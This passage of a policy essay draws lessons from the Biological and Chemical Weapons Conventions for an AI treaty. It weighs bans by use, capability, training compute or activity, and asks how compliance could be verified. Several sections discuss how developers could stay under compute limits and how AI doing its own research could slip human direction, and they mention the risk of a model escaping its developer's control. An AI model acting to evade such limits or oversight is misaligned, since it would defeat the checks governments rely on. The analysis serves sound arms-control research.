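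The export losses would have come from the treaty's trade rules, which are its most transferable feature. Since April 2000, the convention has barred members from trading Schedule 2 chemicals with countries outside it. For the more common chemicals, the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Regime for Schedule 3 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals* requires the buyer's government to certify how the buyer will use them. These rules gave governments with no chemical weapons and no strong views about them a practical reason to sign.

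Trade rules of this kind work only if most of the important suppliers have joined the treaty, and even then they don't persuade every country to join. Egypt, Israel and North Korea have all put up with the restrictions because they care more about their security. MIRI's draft treaty would similarly keep advanced chips from countries that refused to join. That might well persuade a country that wanted a few data centres, but it would be much less likely to persuade one that believed its survival depended on having the best AI.

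The effect of the inspections is harder to judge, because so many other circumstances were also favourable. The United States, for instance, had begun destroying its stockpile years before the OPCW had any inspectors. The closest thing to a controlled comparison is the earlier ban on biological weapons, which had the support of the same two superpowers and covered weapons that people found just as repellent, but had no inspectors.

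## What the Biological Weapons Convention shows about a ban without inspections

The governments that negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention chose not to give it inspectors. A British draft of 1969 would have let the UN Secretary-General investigate claims that a country had used biological weapons. The Soviet Union opposed this, and the United States did not insist on it. President Richard Nixon had renounced biological weapons in November 1969, partly because his advisers thought they were of little use to a country with nuclear weapons. If the advisers were right, the United States would lose little when another country cheated.

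When the Biological Weapons Convention took effect in March 1975, the Soviet Union, one of the three governments that kept the treaty's official copies, was already expanding what became the largest biological weapons programme in history.

### A short ban that covers almost everything

Parties to the BWC may not develop, make, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological weapons, or help anyone else to get them. The treaty defines these weapons by their purpose, under a general purpose criterion that the CWC later borrowed, so a laboratory may grow dangerous microbes to make a vaccine. The ban also covers equipment designed to spread disease in an attack. Unlike the CWC, the BWC has no lists of agents and no thresholds.

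The CWC covered Novichoks before anyone listed them, and the BWC likewise covers pathogens that nobody has discovered yet, as the analyst Richard Guthrie notes in CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Lewis's *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (2026) reports that in August 2026 researchers in the United States used AI to design new viruses. Those viruses attack only bacteria such as E. coli, but a government that designed one to attack people would be breaking the treaty.

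A government that used an AI model to develop biological weapons would breach the Biological Weapons Convention before it had made any, because the ban covers development as well as production. It must also prevent anyone on its territory from doing the same. Dario Amodei suggested to the Security Council a narrow agreement against this use of AI. Such a ban largely exists in law already, but the parties have no agreed way of checking compliance.

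The convention's lack of thresholds is a weakness. If a laboratory kept two kilograms of anthrax spores and said it was testing a vaccine, other governments could object that this was far too much, but no organisation has the job of deciding who is right.

### Reports, consultations and complaints

Since 1987 the parties have exchanged yearly reports about their high-security laboratories, defence research, vaccine factories, unusual outbreaks and past weapons programmes. By 9 December 2025, 117 of the 189 parties (62 percent) had reported that year, according to CBW Events' *Slow reading* (2025). This was a record for the sixth year running. A state that doesn't report faces no penalty, and nobody visits the laboratories to check the reports. The Soviet Union's reports in the late 1980s left out its weapons programme.

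The treaty's whole staff is a four-person support unit in Geneva, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025). The unit organises meetings, collects the reports and helps countries write laws. The OPCW has roughly 500 staff for a treaty of about the same size.

A government that suspects another of violating the convention can ask for consultations, and the parties can hold a formal meeting about the accusation. They held one in 1997 at Cuba's request, after Cuba accused the United States of dropping crop-eating insects on the island from a plane. The parties could not resolve the accusation because they had no investigators to send.

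The remaining step is a complaint to the Security Council, which may investigate. The only such complaint came from Russia, in 2022, about American support for laboratories in Ukraine. Only Russia and China voted for the Russian draft resolution. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained. The accusation was baseless, but the United States could have vetoed an investigation even if it had been well founded. The Soviet Union could also have vetoed an investigation of itself in the 1980s.

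In 1987, the General Assembly gave the Secretary-General a separate power to investigate reports of chemical or biological weapons use. His team needs the host country's permission to enter, and it cannot investigate weapons production alone.

### The Soviet programme

In the early 1970s, around the time it signed the BWC, the Soviet government created Biopreparat, a network of institutes that officially made medicines and vaccines. Some did, but others developed antibiotic-resistant plague, grew smallpox virus and prepared to produce anthrax by the tonne. The programme, which also included military laboratories, employed tens of thousands of people.

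In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military compound in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. The KGB took the hospital records, and the authorities blamed meat from infected animals, which was plausible because people do catch anthrax that way.

The United States asked for an explanation in March 1980 under the treaty's consultation article, and the Soviet government repeated the story about the meat. In 1988 Soviet doctors presented it to scientists in America. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had urged Nixon to give up biological weapons, found it plausible.

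Two Sverdlovsk pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had hidden tissue samples and notes from the autopsies, which showed that the victims had breathed the spores in. In 1992 Meselson finally got permission to bring a team to the city. They interviewed families and worked out where each victim had been on the day of the leak. Most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the compound, and sheep and cows had died along the same line in villages up to 50 kilometres away. By then Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, had admitted that the military was responsible.

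The accident exposed only one site, and outsiders learned about the wider programme from people who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989, and the American and British leaders privately pressed Mikhail Gorbachev about what Pasechnik had revealed. In January 1991 the Soviet Union let British and American experts visit four institutes. The experts saw very large fermenters and a chamber for testing explosions, but their hosts denied having a weapons programme.

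Soviet experts made a return visit to the United States that December. One of them was Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's deputy head, who later wrote under the name Ken Alibek. He had believed the Americans were secretly continuing their own programme, but he saw abandoned buildings. He emigrated to the United States the following year and described the Soviet programme in detail.

Wasil and colleagues take the case as evidence that a treaty can't rely on states to report on themselves. That is clearly right, but Alibek's mistake about the United States shows another problem with having no inspectors. The United States had stopped its program but had no convincing way to prove it. Soviet officials who wanted to continue theirs could therefore tell their colleagues, and perhaps themselves, that they were only keeping up with the Americans.

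Yeltsin ordered an end to the programme in April 1992. That September, Russia agreed to let the Americans and British visit its laboratories, but the visits ended within a few years, and Russia never opened its main military sites. The American government says that Russia still has an offensive programme, Russia denies it, and outsiders are no better able to settle the matter than they were in 1980.

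### Twenty-one measures and a protocol

The treaty's members began trying to add verification in 1991, soon after the Soviet revelations, by asking a group of government experts to study what was technically possible. By 1993 the experts had assessed 21 measures. Inspectors could carry out some of them from a distance, such as reading scientific publications, tracking exports and studying satellite pictures. Others required entering facilities to interview staff, check accounts, identify equipment and take samples. The experts concluded that no single measure would be enough, but that combinations could help. For example, a fermenter by itself is weak evidence of a weapons program, but the suspicion is much stronger if it stands in a guarded building whose scientists have stopped publishing, and the country makes no vaccine that would need it.

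Governments started negotiating a binding protocol to the convention in 1995. By spring 2001 the chairman had a draft of about 200 pages. It would have required states to declare their most relevant sites, including defence laboratories and vaccine plants. A new organisation would have visited some of these at random and investigated accusations at short notice. Its members could have suspended the rights of a state that broke the rules.

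In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol and said editing could not fix it. American officials argued that the protocol would not catch cheats, because a government could do its weapons work at an undeclared site or clean up before the inspectors arrived. They also said that visits would expose commercial secrets and defence research.

Both objections could be true. Inspections could miss a weapon and still expose a trade secret, because an honest company would show inspectors its real production methods, while a dishonest government would show them an innocent vaccine plant. The risk to trade secrets is greater in biology because a drug company's most valuable secret may be a strain of microbe that it has spent years improving, and anyone who leaves with a live sample can grow more. The American drug industry lobbied against routine visits, whereas the chemical industry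 had supported the CWC.

The United States did have defence secrets to protect. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed several, including a small germ factory that the Pentagon had built in Nevada from ordinary commercial equipment to find out whether terrorists could do the same unnoticed. They probably could, which supports the American claim that inspectors would miss things. But a foreign government that discovered such a plant would have had good reason to suspect a weapons programme, which is a strong argument for letting inspectors in.

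The American standard was also too high, because verification can be useful without catching every cheat. Under the protocol, a government would have had to keep its weapons work away from its best declared laboratories, invent a history for each site that inspectors might visit, and trust more people to lie. Random visits would have caused the most trouble at places like the Soviet programme's institutes, which employed thousands and posed as civilian. They would have done little to hinder a programme as small as the Nevada plant.

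### The working group of 2022

The members did not seriously return to verification for 21 years. In December 2022 they set up a working group on strengthening the treaty and gave it 60 days of negotiations over four years. Verification is one of the group's seven topics. The group works by consensus, so any party can block the result.

The BWC working group missed its target of finishing by the end of 2025, as CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting* (2025) reports. Delegates had agreed on about 60 percent of the draft report when their February 2026 session began. By late August they had agreed on 93.5 percent, including passages accepted only informally, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). If they don't adopt the whole report, none of them has to stand by the passages already accepted.

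The draft would create a body of scientific advisers and another to help countries with peaceful biology. The delegates broadly agree that the treaty's next review conference, in 2027, should set up another working group to study verification. If that happens, four years of talks will have led to further discussion of measures that experts had already listed in 1993.

Governments disagree even about the terms of that discussion. Some insist that verification must be legally binding to be worth anything, while others want to consider voluntary measures as well. The United States raised questions about the phrase "legally-binding" in August, and had earlier wanted the new group to consider only the bans on having weapons and the duty to destroy them. Other countries want verification to cover the treaty's promise to share equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes, because they resent the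 export controls that rich countries impose in the name of security. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes these controls as still deeply contested. The promise of benefits may have attracted these countries to the treaty, but it also gives them a reason to withhold agreement.

Guthrie attributes the recent objections mainly to Iran and Russia. Russia's procedural objections had already cut the treaty's annual meeting in December 2025 from three days to one, according to CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025). The Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference warned in August that the whole process "risks imploding" without an agreement. Some delegates were privately wondering whether to work instead through the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which covers the use of both biological and chemical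 weapons.

When the last five-day session opened on 7 December 2026, the delegates had not yet adopted a final report. Guterres urged them to reach consensus that week, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports that he reminded them the treaty still has no way to verify compliance.

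### Trump's offer of an AI system

In September 2025 Trump told the General Assembly that his government would pioneer an AI system to verify the BWC, which seemed to reverse 24 years of American policy. Several specialists, including Fluegel (2025) at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, then sketched how AI might help. In October the United States (2025) repeated the offer in the Assembly's disarmament committee, but now described it as a "suite" of modern tools for enforcing and carrying out the treaty as well as verifying it.

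The United States never gave details of its offer. *A very thin gruel, indeed*, by the arms control researcher Jean Pascal Zanders in The Trench, describes a lunchtime event that American officials held in Geneva on 15 December 2025. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, suggested that AI could help governments fill in their yearly reports, flag worrying research, watch supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He mentioned verification only in his last paragraph and did not connect it to AI. The United States submitted no working paper to the negotiators. Guthrie's daily accounts of the February and August 2026 sessions record American objections to various phrases, but no proposal for an AI system.

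Some of DiNanno's ideas are good. Screening DNA orders could stop a terrorist from buying the parts of a virus. Software could compare thousands of publications, purchases and satellite pictures, the kind of combination the experts of 1993 recommended. It might well have detected that scientists at Soviet institutes had suddenly stopped publishing.

But software can only analyse the evidence it gets. More than a third of the parties send no yearly report, and a cheating government will send a false one. If the system detected a possible violation, somebody would still have to inspect the site, and the treaty gives nobody the right to do that. Russia and China would also have no reason to accept an accusation based on a model trained by an American company. Before an AI system could be one "that everyone can trust", outsiders would have to test it and agree on its data, which would require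 another verification agreement.

### Why biology is hard to inspect

The British ink factory in the previous section had to account for 47 tonnes of a chemical. Checking quantities works there because the chemical does not multiply. An inspector would learn very little by checking quantities of bacteria, because some double every half hour in good conditions and so multiply a millionfold in ten hours. A government could destroy its whole stock before an inspection, keep one vial in a freezer and start again after the inspectors left.

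It is also hard to identify a weapons program by its equipment. A fermenter that grows bacteria for a vaccine can grow them for a bomb, and the machines that dry and mill the product can also serve either purpose. Lewis recalls that negotiators once considered restricting breweries. A weapons laboratory can also be small enough to fit inside a hospital or university, where satellite photographs would not show it.

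Defensive research adds a further difficulty. Scientists need a dangerous germ to test a vaccine against it, and they may reasonably want to know how an enemy could make the germ more dangerous. A laboratory working on protection could therefore do the same experiment as one developing a weapon.

Still, inspectors with enough power can succeed. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council gave UN inspectors sweeping access to Iraq, which denied having made biological weapons and disguised its main anthrax factory as a producer of animal feed. The inspectors' best clue was the nutrient mixture in which laboratories grow bacteria. Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of it in 1988, though its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year, and some 17 tonnes were missing. Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had produced biological agents, but admitted putting them into weapons only after a senior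 official defected the next month. The inspections took four years and depended on Iraq being defeated, under sanctions and careless in its purchases, and no great power would accept inspections on those terms.

### How far AI resembles biology

Whether AI is as hard to inspect as biology depends on which stage of its life an inspector is looking at:

| | Biological weapons | Training a frontier model | Copying and running a finished model |
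|---|---|---|---|
| Space needed | A few rooms | A huge data centre | From a few machines to a data centre |
| Essential material | A vial of microbes | Many thousands of advanced chips | A file and some chips |
| Suppliers | Many, all over the world | Very few makers of the best chips | None for the file, once somebody has a copy |
| Innocent uses of the same equipment | Vaccines, medicines, beer | Most other work with AI | Nearly any office work |

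Training a frontier model is much easier to detect than a germ laboratory. A data centre that draws as much electricity as a city takes months or years to build, and satellites can see its power lines and cooling equipment. Its chips come from so few factories that governments could count them and perhaps check what they were being used for. An AI inspectorate would therefore have a fairly short list of places to visit and a scarce component to track, neither of which the BWC's members have ever had.

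However, knowing where a data centre is does not reveal what it is being used for. The same chips can train a model to design medicines or to break into banks' computer systems, and the developer may not know all of a model's abilities in advance. Fermenters pose the same problem. AI safety research also has its own version of the defence problem, because a company has to find out whether its model can help make a pathogen in order to prevent it from doing so.

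A finished model is more like a microbe. Anyone with the file can copy it perfectly in hours, and a thief can take a copy while leaving the original in place. An inspector could watch a company delete a dangerous model without knowing whether another copy existed. The model is also a company's most valuable secret, so AI companies will argue, with some justification, that inspections could expose it, as the drug industry argued about samples.

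Knowledge spreads in AI as it does in biology, and no treaty can take back a better training method once it is public. If the estimates in MIRI's draft treaty are roughly right, such methods could let developers train a model of today's ability in a much smaller facility within several years. For any given level of ability, the large data centres that make inspection easier will be needed only temporarily, which is a good reason to agree on inspections while developers still need them.

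### What a ban can do by itself

*Statement on Biological Weapons* (Lentzos, 2025) calls the BWC the world's "foundational norm" against these weapons. doc.surf's encyclopedia article *Biological Weapons Convention* notes that no state today says it has or wants biological weapons. Guthrie argues that biological weapons never spread as widely as many people feared, and he gives the treaty much of the credit.

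The convention surely deserves some credit. A government that wants biological weapons has to hide them from its own scientists, allies and press, and anyone who knows about them could reveal them, as the Soviet scientist Vladimir Pasechnik did when he defected to Britain. The government can't display the weapons or openly threaten anyone with them, so they lose much of their value as a deterrent. Without the treaty, Britain and the United States could still have complained to Gorbachev about the Soviet program, but he could have replied that it was none of their business.

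It is hard to say how much credit the convention deserves, because the weapons were unattractive anyway. As Lewis points out, they are unpredictable and may infect the attacker's own side. The United States gave them up before the treaty, and the Soviet Union expanded its programme after signing it. The norm seems to have worked best on governments that had little desire for the weapons, and to have made the others more secretive.

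The BWC shows the risk of signing a ban first and hoping to add verification later. Its parties have had half a century to add verification and still have not done so. Once the treaty existed, governments that disliked inspections could block them without appearing to favour biological weapons. A framework convention on AI could easily follow the same course. An AI convention should therefore contain at least a basic right of inspection from the start, even if the details have to wait.

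An unverified ban makes the most sense when a country would gain little by cheating. For example, neither the United States nor China would become much safer by breaking their promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons. A country would gain much more by breaking a ban on training more capable AI models. Nixon could accept the risk that others would cheat on a biological weapons ban because the United States still had nuclear weapons. A government that stopped building frontier AI while its rival secretly continued might have no comparable protection.

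## Can a treaty say what it forbids when AI is general-purpose?

An inspector at a data centre has to know what would count as a violation. Many of the chemicals used in weapons also have everyday uses, and the CWC bans them as weapons while still allowing waterworks and ink factories to use them. The summary of Irakli Beridze's podcast interview is therefore only half right to contrast narrow chemical weapons with general-purpose AI, which implies that diplomats could define the weapons but may struggle to define dangerous AI.

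A treaty's definition can cover harmless work or miss dangerous work, and correcting one error usually makes the other worse. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned, describes a useful threshold as a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what is measurable. Governments worry that an AI model could help someone start a pandemic or could escape its developer's control, but the easiest thing to measure is how much computation went into training it, which does not directly measure either risk.

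A treaty could draw the line in four main ways:

| Line drawn by | What an inspector would check | Harmless work it catches | Danger it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Products, contracts and records of what users asked for | Little, if the list of forbidden uses is short | Loss of control, and uses that nobody records |
| Capability | Results of tests on the model | Models for vaccine research or for repairing software | Abilities that testers overlook or that somebody adds later |
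| Training compute | Chips, running times and training records | Large models for medicine or weather forecasting | Small, efficient models, and extra computation after training |
| Activity | Research plans, computer logs and interviews with staff | Routine engineering and some safety research | Secret projects, and research under another name |

### A ban by purpose

The wording of the CWC's general purpose criterion would be easy to copy into an AI treaty. The OPCW's published treaty text lists the permitted purposes in only four lines, one of which ends with "other peaceful purposes", so the drafters did not have to foresee every use of chlorine. An AI treaty could likewise let states develop and use AI for any peaceful purpose and no other.

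An inspector would find this rule very hard to apply to AI. The ink company chose its purpose before it bought the thiodiglycol, and that purpose determined how much it needed. An AI company trains one model, and then millions of customers decide what to do with it. The same model can help both a vaccine researcher and a terrorist, and neither use depletes a stock that an inspector could measure. No amount of AI is obviously too much for answering questions, so an inspector couldn't infer a forbidden purpose from quantity, as they could if someone claimed to need half a tonne of sarin for testing antidotes.

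Purpose is also the wrong test for loss of control, because such a loss is unintended. A laboratory could build AGI for a good purpose, such as curing cancer, and still lose control of it.

Another part of the CWC's definition applies better to AI. It counts shells and other devices as chemical weapons if they were "specifically designed" to kill with poison. Similarly, if a developer trains a model on recipes for nerve agents and removes its safeguards, the training data is good evidence of the developer's intent, and an inspector could examine it. A ban on such systems would prohibit very little harmless work, but it would miss a general model that learned the same chemistry from textbooks.

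Single-purpose products are also the easiest to ban in domestic law. In May 2026 European Union negotiators reached a provisional deal to ban "nudifier" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people, according to AI Law Wiki's *International Legislation*. To ban particular uses of a general-purpose model, regulators would have to monitor what people ask it to do. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that this intrudes on users' privacy much more than monitoring training does. Ansari rated twenty methods of controlling models in use and found none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. So a ban on particular uses might restrain a company's customers, but it would be weakest against governments, the parties a treaty binds.

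In *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, Chesterman (2021) proposed global "red lines" against weaponised or uncontainable AI. Weaponisation is a way of using AI, but whether a developer can contain a model depends largely on what the model can do.

### Testing what a model can do

Capability thresholds come closest to what people fear. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test in which novices work through a simulation of the main steps of a biological attack, with and without a model's help. Suppose 5 in 100 succeed alone and 15 in 100 succeed with the model. The model has tripled their chances, but diplomats drafting a treaty would still have to decide how much help is too much, and scientists can't settle that for them.

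Useful models will often cross such a threshold. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of flaws in major operating systems without human help, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The same ability can help software companies repair their products and criminals break into them. A treaty could license such models instead of banning them, but then it would have to regulate customers as well as developers.

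A reassuring test result does not prove that a model is safe, because the testers may not have thought of the right task, and a customer can later add abilities by retraining the model or connecting it to other software. A treaty that named a particular test would also soon need a new one, because models master most benchmarks within years or even months, as Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) note in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

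A bigger drawback is that nobody can test a model until it exists, and by then there may be copies that no inspector can find. Barnett (2026), who also worked on MIRI's draft treaty, concludes in *The Closing Window* that it is far easier to stop developers from training a dangerous model than to contain it afterwards. Testing at intervals during training would help, because the developer could stop when the results came close to the limit, but it would work badly if an ability appeared suddenly between two tests.

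### Counting the arithmetic

Training compute is a much cruder measure of danger, but a developer can calculate it before training starts. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) defends compute limits because they give regulators an objective number to act on before a model has uncontrollable abilities.

Several governments have put such numbers into law. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against attackers. Lighter duties, mainly documentation, begin at 10²³. California's law, SB 53, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. CSIS reports that its main targets are developers with yearly revenue of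 at least $500 million, and that New York adopted the same criterion. President Biden's 2023 executive order also required reports above 10²⁶ operations until Trump revoked it.

Developers who cross any of these thresholds face paperwork, testing or security requirements, but they may still train the model. If a legislature sets a threshold badly, some developers fill in unnecessary forms and others escape scrutiny. An error would be far more serious in a ban such as MIRI's, which would prohibit all training above 10²⁴ FLOP.

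Compute is also a poor guide to which models are most capable. According to CSIS, in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed three models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. GPT-5 is not among the three, yet Ho and colleagues score it at 2.65 on their scale of ability, higher than GPT-4.5 at 2.09.

A developer can deliberately stay below the limit. Ansari lists four techniques that other researchers have identified: retraining a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, enlarging a model, and letting a finished model compute for longer before it answers. The last technique adds nothing to the training total. In Ansari's example, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations of training when the model answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ if the model can make many attempts. Retraining typically takes less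 than 1 percent of the original computation, according to Ansari's earlier *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

New York's legislators tried to close one of these gaps by naming distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger one's output. They later deleted the reference. CSIS suggests they probably did so because they understood that the next small but powerful model might come from a different technique.

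An article from the law firm Cravath mentions other possible measures, such as revenue, the number of users and the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model). Revenue and users are easy to check, but they would miss a model that a company uses only in its own laboratory, because it has no customers and earns nothing directly.

### How fast the number goes out of date

Even a developer with no wish to evade the rules will gradually slip under a fixed limit as training methods improve. Ho and colleagues estimated how quickly this happens. They used results from 38 benchmarks to put 179 models on a single scale of ability, and then fitted a simple equation:

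ability = *k* × log(training compute) + *b*

Here *k* is how much ability increases with extra compute, and *b* is the quality of the training method. The average *k* across three families of Meta's Llama models was 0.168. Among the leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed level of ability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

If a model takes 10²⁶ operations today, an equally capable one would later take:

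| | Threefold improvement a year | Sixfold | Twentyfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one year | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 5.0 × 10²⁴ |
| After two years | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²³ |
| After three years | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ | 1.3 × 10²² |

The central estimate is a sixfold improvement per year. MIRI's draft treaty cites threefold, and the twentyfold figure comes from the Llama 3.1 models alone, a result that Ho and colleagues distrust. Their full range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold, and they lacked the data to check whether the rate is the same for very large models as for small ones. Sixfold is therefore too uncertain to plan on exactly, but at that rate, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations would need fewer than even the European threshold about fifteen months later.

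Some frontier models already fall below California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Jared Kaplan, a founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less computation than that to train (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). Sam McCandlish, another founder, said that people often overestimate the computation behind Anthropic's models (凤凰网, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). A regulator who relied on outside estimates could therefore misjudge whether a model exceeds the threshold.

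On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called the disclosure "really bad news" for most proposed agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's largest models could still be above 10²⁶. Both may be right, because SB 53 would still apply to Anthropic if it had trained even one model above the threshold, but the law's definition of a frontier model would leave out several that are at the frontier.

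A limit on pretraining loss would not erode in this way, because a more efficient method would only bring a developer to the limit sooner. The loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so a lower number is better. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. But as Kaplan explains, loss does not depend on the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. A developer could stop at the permitted loss and still make the model much more capable afterwards.

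### Banning an activity

A treaty could instead forbid a kind of research, such as using AI to improve AI without human direction. Biologists set similar limits in 1975, when more than a hundred of them met at Asilomar in California and agreed to match their safety precautions to the risk of each gene-splicing experiment and to put off the most dangerous ones. Many countries soon turned the guidelines into laws or conditions for funding. Chesterman notes that almost all of these biologists worked at public institutions and were confident that their colleagues would comply. AI companies are competitors and have much less reason to trust one another.

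"Without human direction" is also hard to define. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate uses ratings from Anthropic's own models. Humans supervised the work, but if an engineer approves a hundred of Claude's changes an hour without reading them, it is doubtful that a human is directing the work. A treaty could require a named person to approve every experiment, but a company could easily find somebody to sign whatever the AI proposed.

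Inspectors would rely heavily on computer logs. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want companies to record every job that runs on their chips, including who ran it, which model and data it used and how long it took. The company would then sort the jobs into research that makes models more capable and everything else. In one of their examples, this research normally takes 66 percent of a company's computing, and 20 percent under a slowdown. Dean and Larsen don't think the basic method would withstand determined cheating, but they argue that extra checks could limit the error to about 6 percent.

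Governments will keep arguing over which research a treaty should allow, because the same work can serve both safety and capability. A technique that lets researchers see what is happening inside a model may also show them how to improve it, and a repair that makes training more reliable helps safe and dangerous models alike. Even with good access, outsiders may not be able to tell how much of a company's research AI is doing. METR's evaluators saw a great deal of confidential material for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but much of it had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain too. The company also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so other experts can't easily check METR's conclusions.

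MIRI's draft pairs its compute limit with a ban on some research, and Barnett thinks governments would need such a restriction to restrain AI for more than a few months. Few people can now advance frontier AI, so a government would struggle to recruit them for a secret project without anyone noticing. It will no longer need to recruit them once AI can do the research itself. A ban on AI that improves AI would therefore be easiest to verify before the technology works well, when governments are least likely to think they need the ban.

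### Changing the numbers in time

Supporters of compute limits accept that any number will go out of date, but reply that a technical body can change it. Article XV of the CWC has a procedure of this kind for the convention's lists of chemicals, which are much easier to change than the rest of the treaty. An ordinary amendment fails if any state votes against it, and takes effect only after every state that voted for it has ratified it. For a change to the lists, the Executive Council has up to 90 days to make a recommendation, and members have another 90 days to object. If nobody objects, the change normally takes effect 180 days after the Director-General announces the approval, so the whole process takes about a year.

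On 16 October 2018, seven months after the Salisbury attack, for which Britain blamed Russia, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of Novichoks to Schedule 1(A) of the Chemical Weapons Convention (OPCW, *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals*, 2019). The Executive Council supported the proposal in January 2019, but Russia had submitted its own list and objected in April, so the decision went to the annual conference. Russia then dropped a group of chemicals that the OPCW's staff thought did not qualify (Costanzi and Koblentz, *Updating the CWC*, 2020). The conference adopted both proposals by consensus in November 2019, and the changes took effect on 7 June 2020, almost twenty months after the first proposal.

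If training methods improve sixfold a year, a compute limit that was right when proposed would be about nineteen times too high after a delay that long. Even if nobody disputed the proposal, the limit would end up six times too high.

A delay also gives those affected time to prepare. In April 2018 Russia announced that it would demolish the institute at Shikhany where former Soviet scientists say the Novichoks originated. Costanzi and Koblentz point out that if the demolition was complete before June 2020, Russia would not have to declare the site under the new rules. An AI developer who knew that a lower limit was coming could similarly rush to finish a training run before it took effect.

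The chemical lists had been incomplete from the beginning. Western governments knew about the Novichoks by the 1990s but kept them off the lists, partly to protect their sources and partly to avoid publicizing a new poison. A laboratory that found a far cheaper way to train a dangerous model would have similar reasons to keep quiet, and a technical body can't adjust a limit to account for a method it doesn't know about.

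An AI treaty could be updated faster than the CWC. The European Commission can revise the AI Act's thresholds without the full approval of Parliament, according to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. Officials can also designate a model as a systemic risk even if training it took fewer than 10²⁵ operations. MIRI's draft would let the head of its technical body tighten a limit immediately, for thirty days. A treaty could also lower the limit automatically every few months unless members voted to stop it, so that a deadlock would not leave the limit too high. Any of these methods should be fast enough to keep up with sixfold improvement, if states are willing to give officials or a formula that much power.

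Even quick updates would not keep a compute limit useful forever. A gaming card that managed 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would perform about 3 × 10²¹ in a year. At sixfold improvement a year, it would take slightly less than six years before a single card could, in a year of running, train the equivalent of a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today. The trend may well slow down before then, but if it doesn't, a limit low enough to stop dangerous training will first cover universities and small companies, and eventually computers in people's homes.

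The CWC was slow to list Novichoks, but this left no gap in what it prohibited because its general ban already covered them. An AI treaty whose only rule was a training-compute limit of 10²⁶ operations would have no general ban to cover dangerous models trained with less compute.

Barnett offers a definition that could serve as the basis for a general ban. He calls a model catastrophically dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe directly, could substantially help to build another system that would, or could do either after modification. The part about modification might cover almost any powerful model. A developer could also break the rule unknowingly, since nobody can be sure what a model will be able to do before training it. A criminal court should hesitate to convict anyone for a violation they could not foresee.

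The definition would work better as an obligation on governments. They could use it to demand an explanation or an inspection, while engineers followed precise numbers in an annex, much as the CWC combines a general ban with detailed lists. But two governments could disagree in good faith about whether a model was catastrophically dangerous, which they could not do about half a tonne of sarin. The treaty would have to give somebody the power to decide, and governments would have reason to contest who held it.

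## Can compliance with AI rules be verified?

If governments agreed to require a licence for training any model using more than 10²⁶ operations, inspectors would have to check what companies were doing in reported data centres and look for unreported ones. Nuclear inspectors have done both jobs for decades, and they have been much better at the first.

### The nuclear template

Countries that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must tell the IAEA how much nuclear material they have and where they keep it. Inspectors check these figures against records and measurements, much as the OPCW does at an ink factory. Between visits they rely on cameras and seals that show whether anyone has opened a container. They aim to detect the loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium, an amount the IAEA treats as roughly enough for a bomb.

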